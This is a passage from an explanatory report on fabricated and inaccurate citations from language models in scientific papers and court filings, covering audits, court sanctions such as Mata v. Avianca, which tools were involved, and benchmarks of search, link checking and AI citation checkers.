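None of the audits can show which model produced a reference or whether search was on. Authors occasionally name the tool they used. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who hunts for fabricated papers, found a garbled reference to his own work in a 2026 article in the *International Dental Journal*. One of its authors told *Nature* that a language model had suggested the reference and that the team had used ChatGPT to find literature. This account doesn't include the model's version or settings.

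The share of published references that are fabricated is *u* × *r* × *s*, where *u* is the share of references that authors take from a model, *r* is the model's fabrication rate, and *s* is the share of fabricated references that survive checking. As a hypothetical example, suppose that authors take 5% of their references from a model that fabricates 40%, and that a tenth of the fabrications survive. The published rate is 0.2%. If authors later take 20% from a model that fabricates 15%, and a tenth still survive, the published rate rises to 0.3%, even though the model's fabrication rate has fallen by more than half.

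The rise in fabricated references through 2025 could therefore have happened even as models improved. It would also be unsurprising if they hadn't improved, since more and more researchers were using such tools. In the 26-model test, OpenAI's models fabricated medical references at about the same rate from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Zhao and colleagues point out that fabricated references kept increasing despite advances in reasoning models and in systems that retrieve sources.

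The audits also lag behind the models. With a delay of 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, the biomedical articles published in early 2026 were submitted between about June and November 2025, before GPT-5.2 and well before GPT-5.5. *Testing Our Foundations* uses data up to 1 April 2026. None of these audits can yet show whether published papers reflect the lower rate that Topaz and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5.

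### Government and development reports

These archives do not include reports by public bodies, so the evidence on those reports consists of individual cases. Retraction Watch reported in late 2025 that a World Bank paper on obesity trends contained at least 14 fake references. Zhao and colleagues cite a *Science* article about Trump administration officials who played down fake citations in the May 2025 Make America Healthy Again report on children's health.

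Cases like these show that a false reference can reach a document meant to guide policy, but not how often this happens. Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common in government reports than in science, because scientific papers are peer reviewed and covered by large indexes. That is plausible, but they did not measure it.

### Bans, rejections and retractions

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. 404 Media reported that they lose access to arXiv for a year, and after that a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them. Dietterich gave hallucinated references as an example of sufficient evidence for the penalty. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, noted that Dietterich announced this on X and not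 on a formal arXiv page.

arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a somewhat more flexible practice to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, and some, depending on the reason for the suspension, must submit peer-reviewed work first. The restriction typically ends after three such papers. All co-authors are normally responsible if they agreed to be listed. Enforcement may be the weak point, and Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* puts that doubt in its title. Before the new penalty, arXiv's moderators already rejected papers with false references disproportionately often, yet Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the false references still got through.

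ICLR, a machine-learning conference, treats fabricated references as a breach of its code of ethics and rejects such papers without review. The organisers of ACL (2026), a leading conference on language processing, found non-existent references in over 100 papers they had already accepted. They rejected all of these papers, and the authors must now go through the normal resubmission process.

Journals probably stop many false references before publication, perhaps by rejecting the manuscripts that contain them, but they seldom correct the false references in papers they accept. Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, told *Nature* that the company's program flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published work. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references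 remained in the published versions.

Corrections after publication are rarer still. At the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Among the exceptions, Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. Tay writes that it also retracted an article on bowel surgery after a librarian found that 12 of the 14 references did not exist. The author told Retraction Watch (2026) that she had submitted the list by mistake, then supplied a second list that contained more non-existent works.

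Researchers disagree about whether a paper should be retracted for one false reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary on the Lancet audit that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. Topaz would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on the false references, and would correct a paper with one or two incidental ones. David Resnik, a research-integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, takes a similar view.

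False references that stay in print can spread. Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the false references his team found, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care. Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that papers cite but nobody can locate. An author who looks up an invented reference there may find an entry and conclude that the work exists.

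## Fabricated citations in court filings

Courts that penalise someone for a false citation normally explain why in a written decision, so law has a public record of fabricated citations that science lacks. For most lawyers, that record begins with *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which lawyers cited the fake *Varghese* opinion.

### Mata v. Avianca

A passenger sued the airline Avianca over an injury, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit. The passenger's lawyers, who had only a limited subscription to legal databases, used ChatGPT to look for precedents and filed a response citing at least six decisions that do not exist. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm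 a combined $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion. He imposed these penalties partly because the lawyers had stood by the citations instead of correcting the record.

Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order. A librarian recalls in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) that the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then added its text, with links to other fake cases. Both removed it within days and now put a warning on decisions that discuss invented authorities. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count, but only one had cited *Varghese*, in a decision about the danger of fake cases. Invented cases therefore seem to spread less easily in law than invented papers do through Google Scholar.

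### How a decision gets on the list

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, began a database of court decisions from around the world that involve false material from generative AI. To be included, a decision must generally find or imply that a party relied on such material, and discuss this in more than a passing remark. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and had 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

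Most false citations may never reach Charlotin's database. The opponent or the judge has to notice the citation, the judge has to write about it and connect it with AI, and Charlotin has to learn of the decision. The database won't include a citation that a lawyer quietly withdraws.

Liu and colleagues count over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, but they merged Charlotin's data with their own, so their figure is not an independent check. The legal databases offer a better check. On 5 June 2026, Lexis had flagged 889 US decisions and Westlaw 797, compared with Charlotin's 1,058 at the start of that month. The three counts are fairly close for federal courts (about 720 for Charlotin, 673 for Lexis and 645 for Westlaw) but differ more for state courts (about 340, 216 and 152). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate tracker for the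 UK reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026.

Not every entry on the list involves a fabricated case. In October 2026, Demir found that 933 of the 2,203 matters then listed involved a misrepresented source. Of Charlotin's 50 entries for 4 to 17 November 2025, 38 involved a citation to at least one nonexistent case, and the other 12 involved only such things as false quotations, misdescribed decisions or an expert's fabricated material.

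The origin of a false citation can also remain unclear. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough but denied using generative AI to write that part, and the court referred her for discipline without settling where the cases came from. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), another tracker of AI failures listed the case anyway and gave generative AI as the system involved. Fabricated citations also predate chatbots. Liu and colleagues mention one in a 2009 federal case in Puerto Rico, though they describe such fabrications as rare.

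### A steep rise, then a fall in 2026

On 25 May 2025 the list had 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month (Willison 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*). In December it had 712, with five or six new ones a day (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*).

Vaquill, which sells access to US legal data, counted the US entries on 12 October 2026. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 already in 2026. Of the 1,492 US entries, 885 (59%) concerned people representing themselves and 587 (39%) concerned lawyers. Most of the rest concerned experts, judges and prosecutors.

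A year earlier, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* had found 160 US cases involving people without a lawyer and 114 involving lawyers, nearly the same split. Both counts grew about fivefold in twelve months. Lawyers evidently followed the trend despite their legal training and their professional duty to check what they sign.

Robert gives the worldwide counts for 2026 by quarter, and they show a decline.

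| Period in 2026 | Decisions | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 4.1 |
| 1 October to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

If decisions arrived at random, a quarterly count of this size would typically vary by about 20 in either direction. The drop from the first quarter to the second could therefore be chance, but the drop from 462 to 376 probably isn't. The last row is the least certain because Charlotin will not yet have found every recent decision. Late finds seem to affect the earlier rows less. Demir counted 1,264 matters from 2026 in mid-October, and the first three quarters totaled 1,273 by late November, so few older decisions had turned up in between.

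### Warnings, fines and suspensions

Most of those caught lose little or no money. Of the 50 entries from November 2025, 11 ended in a warning, 21 list no consequence, and four include a sum of money. Lawyers fare worse than people representing themselves, though by less than headlines suggest. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and a sum of money in 158, with a median of $3,000. The largest sum was $110,204, in an Oregon case where the court found that the lawyers had deleted fake cases from a brief but kept the legal claims those cases were supposed to support.

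The Supreme Court of Ohio went much further on 24 November 2026, when it suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), the court system's official summary, traces how the matter grew:

1. In 2025 she filed a brief for a security company that was suing the city of Cleveland. About two weeks later, the city told the federal court that four of the cases she cited did not exist, and that some quotations were not in the opinions she had named.
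2. The court told her to produce the four cases or explain why she couldn't. She filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them.
3. At a hearing she offered three other cases with similar names or from different years and courts. Under questioning she confirmed that she had used AI and could not find the four cases.
4. In October 2025 the court fined her $7,500, and also found that she had misrepresented seven real cases. She agreed to pay $250 a month, but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

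She had also neglected other clients, one of whom won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. The suspension therefore can't be used to measure the penalty for four fake cases alone.

Other penalties in 2026 were milder. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules and fined two of them $3,000. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for it. In June the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and barred them from practising before it for six months.

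Courts treat similar conduct differently. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded a creditor's lawyer to take care, while Judge Hamilton, dissenting, wanted a sanction like those in the court's other recent cases. Several courts have considered how honest lawyers were after the fabrications were found. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

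A New York foreclosure appeal shows how little tolerance courts have for error. The defendant's lawyer cited six nonexistent cases in his opening brief and added more after the other side pointed them out, for a total of 23 fake citations. According to *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, he told the judges that 90% of his citations were accurate, but they sanctioned him $5,000 for the fakes. A model with a 10% fabrication rate would have ranked best in the 26-model medical test.

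In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate. Demir notes that Texas has proposed a similar duty for everyone who signs a filing, and that California now requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule on certifying AI use but decided against it.

### Which tools people had used

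Most decisions don't identify the AI tool. Among the 587 US entries involving lawyers in Vaquill's count, Charlotin recorded the tool as "Implied" in 321 and "Unidentified" in 145. He named a product in 117, or one in five. Pfefferkorn had found a named product in 34 of 114 such cases a year earlier. Four of the 50 entries from November 2025, which include other countries and people without lawyers, name a product.

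ChatGPT accounts for about half of the named products in both counts, with 18 of 34 cases in 2025 and about 57 of 117 in 2026. This may only reflect how many people use it. Tools sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw's and Lexis's AI products, come next with 30 to 40 of the 117 cases, followed by Anthropic's Claude with 14. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that those caught were most often using chatbots, but this is uncertain because four in five of the tools are unknown. Legal products may also be overrepresented among the named tools, since lawyers who name one are usually explaining themselves to a judge, and a respected legal product is a better excuse than a free chatbot.

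In each of the decisions below, a small selection, the AI tool is known. They mainly show how rarely anyone can tell whether an error came from the model's memory or from its search.

| Kind of tool | Decision | What the person had used |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering from memory | *Mata v. Avianca* (US, 2023) | ChatGPT, before most users had search |
| Chatbot that could search | *United States v. Czartorski* (US, 2025) | ChatGPT, to find favourable arguments in a list of cases |
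| Chatbot that could search | *QTR v BXD* (New Zealand, 2025) | ChatGPT |
| Chatbot that could search | *Clarke v State of Queensland* (Australia, 2025) | ChatGPT |
| Search engine with AI answers | *Choksi v IPS* (UK, 2025) | Google AI Overview |
| Search engine with AI answers | High Court case with a Crown prosecutor (UK, 2026) | An AI response during an internet search |
| Legal research tool | *United States v. Farris* (US, 2026) | Westlaw's CoCounsel |
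| Legal research tool | Federal court review of filings (US, October 2026) | A Westlaw AI tool |

Only *Mata* can safely be attributed to a model answering from memory. In the three later ChatGPT cases the product could have searched, but the entries do not show whether it did. In the other four cases the person used a product that looks things up. Of these, the attribution is least certain for the UK prosecutor, because it rests on the Guardian's understanding of what happened, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). *Fletcher* does not fit the table because the lawyer named two legal research products, Casetext and vLex, among her sources, and the court did not establish which source caused the errors.

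The name "ChatGPT" alone also covers everything from GPT-3.5 to the models of late 2026, with and without reasoning, so court records can't show whether o3 or GPT-5 gave lawyers more fake cases than GPT-4o did.

### Who pays for a false citation

The opposing side usually loses time first, because it has to search for a case that does not exist. Avianca's lawyers, the city of Cleveland and the New York lender's lawyer all did this. Some judges now expect it of every lawyer. Currier (2026) quotes an *ABA Journal* report that judges are also growing frustrated with "non-offending counsel", the lawyers on the other side. Courts can make the offender pay some of the opponent's costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay opposing counsel up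 to $10,000. A court can't recover the time of its own clerks and judges this way. Liu and colleagues point out that US federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025.

Clients may lose more than money, since Pfefferkorn notes that lawyers have filed briefs with fabricated citations in criminal prosecutions and in cases about ending a parent's rights. If nobody notices, a false citation can also decide a case. A Georgia trial judge signed a divorce order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on apparently fake cases. An appeals court later vacated it. In *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, an Ars Technica article, experts warn that this could become common in overworked lower courts. Charlotin's list can't include such orders if nobody appeals them.

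People representing themselves are the least able to check citations. Many US opinions are available only through paid databases, and some litigants do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Liu and colleagues note that in Canada, the free database CanLII holds most court opinions, so judges can reasonably expect anyone to look up a citation. They also found that US courts' guides for people without a lawyer do not mention AI.

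Cost may also be a problem for small law firms. In Pfefferkorn's 2025 sample, 90% of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. But small firms make up much of the profession, so this doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless or that their tools are worse.

### Whether the counts reflect the models

Liu and colleagues cite the growing number of filings as evidence that better models have not solved the problem. That is a fair reading, but the increase doesn't mean that models got worse. Entries for US lawyers rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025, while the worst recent ChatGPT version in the Princeton drafting experiment fabricated only about five times as often as the best, so things other than the models must also have changed.

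Growing use of AI contributed to fabricated citations in court filings. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in over a third of the complaints its researchers examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. Such estimates can vary widely, since one detector marked anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their detector on filings from Charlotin's list and on filings from before ChatGPT. People may also file more because AI makes drafting cheaper.

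Scrutiny also grew. Few judges in 2023 would have suspected a chatbot when they couldn't find a case, and Charlotin, who started collecting decisions in 2025, may have missed some early ones. As with published papers, wider use alone can hide an improvement in the models. The hypothetical figures below also account for closer scrutiny.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs filed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
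| Share written with AI | 5% | 30% |
| Of those, share with a false citation the author missed | 10% | 5% |
| Of those, share a court notices and discusses | 10% | 30% |
| Decisions on the list | 50 | 450 |

The number of decisions rises ninefold even though AI-written briefs have become half as likely to contain a false citation.

Nobody knows the real values of the middle rows. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares more than 955 US entries with roughly 40 million US cases filed since 2023, which gives a rate of about one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that this understates the risk because it includes only the false citations that someone caught. The 40 million cases must also include many in which nobody used AI or cited a precedent. If 1% (another invented figure) of the roughly 200 million documents filed in those cases were AI-assisted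 briefs, the rate would be about one in 2,100 briefs.

The same caution applies to the fall in 2026, which Charlotin largely attributes to better models and tools. Wider use should have raised the count, so the fall suggests that a smaller share of AI-assisted filings now leads to a listed decision. Better models and tools could explain that, but so could lawyers checking more carefully after three years of sanctions, or judges no longer bothering to write about a familiar mistake. Errors may also have become harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation from February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law, which a simple lookup misses.

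The newest models probably did not cause most of the fall, because rulings can come months after a brief is filed. The Ohio lawyer filed her brief in spring 2025 and the federal court fined her that October, while the Delaware lawyers filed theirs in 2025 and got a ruling in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the first of its models to fabricate far fewer medical references from memory, in April 2026. Few briefs written with it can have led to decisions by September, when the count had already fallen by almost a fifth. Any effect of GPT-5.5 and its successors should appear in decisions from late 2026 and 2027, but the list will not show whether the models remembered more cases or looked them up.

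## What search and checking remove

Readers can seldom tell from a court decision whether a false citation came from a model's memory or from a search. Researchers can tell in controlled tests, because they decide whether the model may search and then check what it returns. Several studies have also measured how many of the remaining errors are caught by authors, reviewers or checking programs.

### Real papers with wrong details

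*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested reference entries written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search on. The study gave each model the title and first author of 931 papers, one at a time, and asked for a BibTeX entry, which typesetting software turns into a reference list item. It then compared up to nine fields per entry, such as journal, pages and DOI, with publisher and database records.

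Of the 23,103 fields that could be checked, 83.6% were right, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.0% came from a different paper or version, and only 1.8% had no identifiable source. Only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct, because a single bad field made an entry faulty. Of the 1,372 faulty entries, 895 had only one or two bad fields, and only 14 had three or more fields from the wrong work.

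By this report's definitions, nearly all of these are references with errors, not fabrications. But fabrication was unlikely because the request already contained a real title and author. The test measures how well a model with search reproduces a record, not whether it would choose real works by itself.

| Papers | Fields correct | Entries fully correct, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 60%–68% |
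| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 43%–50% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 23%–39% |

The models searched for 97.4% of the entries, so a failure to search can't explain the drop in accuracy for recent papers. The researchers infer that the models rely on memory even when search results are available. Search engines may also index new papers poorly, and outsiders can't see whether a model copied a field from a page or recalled it. Search quality matters, since Gemini's accuracy fell by only 9.7 points from popular to recent papers, while Claude's fell by 38.7. The number of sources seems to matter less, since GPT-5 retrieved a median of 50 per entry and Gemini only 8.

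The scoring counted an author field as correct if the first author's surname matched. When the researchers required all the surnames to match, the share of correct author fields fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. Models with search on therefore still get co-authors wrong, though much less often than in the tests of memory.

Looking up the official record fixes about half of the bad fields. The researchers had a program fetch each paper's database record and told the model to revise its entry against it. This raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been right. When GPT-5 and Claude had to search, look up the record and write the entry in a single step, they introduced errors into 4.8%. The improvement somewhat overstates the benefit to an author working from a model's answer, because the program started from the paper's correct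 web address or DOI wherever the researchers had one, and the author may have neither.

### Longer lists

In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, with web search available, to choose references for four questions about cardiac resynchronization therapy. This treatment uses a pacemaker to coordinate the heartbeat of patients with heart failure. When the researchers requested ten references at a time, the model invented none.

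The team then asked for longer lists of only clinical studies published before a given date. The length of each list matched the number of studies in a published systematic review of the same question. This time ChatGPT-5 invented 10 of 59 references (17%), all after the eleventh place in a list.

| Question | References requested | Places after the eleventh | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, broad | 14 | 3 | 0 |
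| Established, specific | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Emerging, broad | 22 | 11 | 9 |
| Emerging, specific | 12 | 1 | 1 |

Only 15 references came after the eleventh place in a list, and ten of them were fabricated. Di Febo and colleagues suggest that this happens when a user requests more references than the genuine evidence can supply. That doesn't quite fit, because the review behind the longest list had found 22 suitable studies. More likely, ChatGPT-5 ran out of studies it had found and filled the remaining places from memory. Eleven is unlikely to be a general limit, because the team submitted each prompt only once and nine of the ten fabrications came from a single list.

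Requesting many references at once also causes errors when the user already knows which papers to ask for. *PaperAsk* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested chat products with search on by requesting BibTeX entries for three, five or ten computer science papers at once, and counted an answer as a failure if any entry was wrong or missing. GPT-5 failed on 9% of the three-paper requests and 78% of the ten-paper requests. If each entry had failed independently at the rate implied by the three-paper requests, only about 27% of the ten-paper requests would have failed.

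Most of GPT-5's failures were incomplete lists. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed less often on ten papers (48%), but it tended to complete its answers with made-up details. An incomplete list is safer because the reader can see that something is missing.

### Web addresses that never existed

Models with search often support a claim with a web address instead of a full reference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested the addresses that ten systems gave in answers to 100 research questions. If an address did not work, the study checked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It counted an address with a copy as a real page that had gone offline, and one without a copy as invented. The archive is incomplete, so the study may have counted some real pages as invented.

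Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not work, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| System | Addresses per answer | Probably invented | Invented addresses per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 113 | 13.3% | 15 |
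| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary search | 16 | 4.8% | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ordinary search | 17 | 3.2% | 0.6 |

More searching did not guarantee fewer invented addresses. The researchers suspect that Google's agent blended patterns from several pages into plausible addresses, while OpenAI's may have cited only pages it had opened. They could not confirm either explanation because the companies do not publish how these systems work. Four smaller OpenAI systems had no pages that had gone offline among their dead addresses, so all of those addresses were probably invented. This suggests that the systems wrote some addresses from memory even though they could search.

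Invented web addresses are fairly easy to remove. Researchers gave three models a small program that tests an address, and let them correct their answers. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses were probably invented, which is inconsistent with the 0.6%. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because sites blocked it or responded too slowly. The much smaller GPT-5-nano also ran the program, but kept proposing addresses that had already failed the test.

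### Real cases that do not support the claim

A working link can still lead to a page that does not support the claim, and in law this accounts for a large part of the errors that remain after search and checking. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three products that use a language model to write answers from documents retrieved from a legal database. The products were Lexis+ AI, which LexisNexis advertised as providing "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

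The test used 202 questions, 40 of them copied from existing question sets and the rest written or adapted for it. The questions included bar exam questions, questions on which courts disagree and questions with a false premise. The researchers registered them publicly before the test so that they could not pick the ones the products got wrong. Legal experts graded every answer. An answer counted as false if it contained a wrong statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. It counted as incomplete if the product declined to answer, missed the question or gave no source.

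| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | False | False, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, one of them Ask Practical Law AI, gave false answers less often than GPT-4 did without search. But the Thomson Reuters products answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave were not significantly more reliable. Ask Practical Law AI had a false-answer rate as low as that of Lexis+ AI mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer, just as abstention lowers fabrication rates.

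The false answers often cited real cases. Asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real Virginia opinion by another judge. The Westlaw product cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. It also reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. The same product still made up some material outright, including a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

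LexisNexis's advertisement could be true in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues argue that citing a real case for a claim it does not support may be more dangerous than inventing a case, because a reader has to open and understand the opinion to notice the error.

These products date from spring 2024, and their makers have changed them since, but the problem probably persists. In the 2026 *HalluHard* test, GPT-5.2 with search on still hallucinated about a third of its legal claims. Misrepresented sources also appear in more than 40% of the cases on Charlotin's list.

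### How much people check

Xu and colleagues received survey replies from 97 researchers and excluded three whose answers contradicted each other. Of the remaining 94, 41.5% said they copy BibTeX entries without checking them. Most respondents get their entries from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, so this habit mainly spreads mistakes in the records of real papers. Fabricated references can get in more directly when researchers cite AI-suggested papers without reading them, which 13 of the 75 AI users (17.3%) admitted to doing.

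Reviewers are a weak safeguard against fabricated references. Of the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 76.7% do not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. When respondents find a suspicious reference, 44.4% either verify it privately or ignore it.

The sample is small, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way for the 41.5% and about 15 for the reviewers. Xu and colleagues recruited through social media and by writing to 300 authors and committee members, so people who care about the subject may have been more likely to answer. People also tend to overstate their diligence. In the same survey, 86.7% reported that they verify references, which is hard to reconcile with 41.5% copying them unchecked.

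Court filings get closer scrutiny because the other side gains from finding an error and judges sanction lawyers for unchecked citations. That scrutiny takes time, so researchers have tested whether AI could do the checking.

### Planting errors to test the checkers

Liu and colleagues built a test called LePhantomCite from 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed before 2022, and the team planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are the model answers from *Large Legal Fictions* that the team had rechecked in Westlaw. A checking system must list every wrong passage. GPT-5 could look up citations in CourtListener, read the opinions and search the web, in up to 30 steps per text.

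The team also tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents. The table shows how many errors of each type the two systems found.

| Error | How the team planted it | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Random numbers and an invented law reporter | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | Name or reporter citation of another real case | 100% | 83.8% |
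| Wrong page within the opinion | An earlier page of the same opinion | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | Altered statement of what the court held | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Both systems were best at finding fabrications. The perfect score on nonexistent citations may overstate this ability, though, because a nonexistent law reporter is a strong clue. The mismatched names are closer to fakes like *Varghese*, and GPT-5 found all of the mismatches too. Both systems had the most trouble with page numbers, partly because many free copies of opinions do not include them.

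### Why most of GPT-5's flags are false alarms

Overall, GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. Recall is the share of the real errors that a system flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5's F1 score of 0.550 and recall of 0.844 give a precision of 0.550 × 0.844 / (2 × 0.844 − 0.550), or about 41%, which matches the 40.8% that Liu and colleagues report. About 59 of every 100 flags were therefore false alarms. The recall figures imply that the 390 texts in the final test contained about 314 errors, so GPT-5 caught about 265 and raised roughly 380 false alarms, or about one per text.

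Gaps in CourtListener explain only a small part of this. Of the 132 correct citations missing from CourtListener, GPT-5 flagged a quarter, or about 33. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%, apparently treating a missing record as proof of fabrication. A few of GPT-5's flags also turned out to be right. The agent had found more than ten typing errors that lawyers made before chatbots existed, and Liu and colleagues corrected their answer key.

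Claude Code was more selective, with 76.1% precision and 62.8% recall, an F1 score of 68.8%. A law clerk relying on it would waste less time on false flags but would miss more than a third of the errors.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain one (1,107 of 4,499), which is far more than in most real briefs. If errors are rarer, a system has fewer to catch, but it still raises false alarms on the correct citations. The figures above imply roughly 0.4 false alarms per correct citation for GPT-5 and 0.06 for Claude Code. If those rates and the recall stayed the same, precision would change as follows:

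| Share of citations with an error | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, as in the test | 41% | 76% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

These are rough estimates, because one citation can produce several flags and real errors differ from planted ones. The middle row is probably closest to an unchecked, model-drafted brief, since GPT-5.1's fabrication rate was 6.57% with search off. In that row, nine out of ten of GPT-5's flags would be wrong. A brief with 40 citations would have about 15 false alarms for every two errors. Reviewing the flags still takes less work than checking all 40 citations by hand, but a clerk who has dismissed ten in a row may check the next one less carefully.

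Length is another obstacle. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the texts, although half of them contain at most two citations. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has over 1,000 citations.

In the *GhostCite* audit of conference papers, Xu and colleagues' program flagged about one reference in 870. It wrongly flagged fewer than one valid reference in a thousand, a far lower rate than either legal system's. Yet 71% of its flags were wrong, because invalid references were even rarer than false alarms. Of the 2,530 flagged references, 1,301 were real papers and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources.

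Asking a chatbot to check the flagged references might not have helped. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge 100 references from the audit, half of them valid, the models were right 38% of the time on average, worse than guessing. This may understate the models' ability, because search may not have worked fully, as in the researchers' benchmark.

### Agreement between models

Naser proposes checking references without a database, by seeing whether several models independently give the same one. A reference that several models give is more likely to exist, because invented references vary from one attempt to the next, while models that have learned a real paper's details tend to give the same record.

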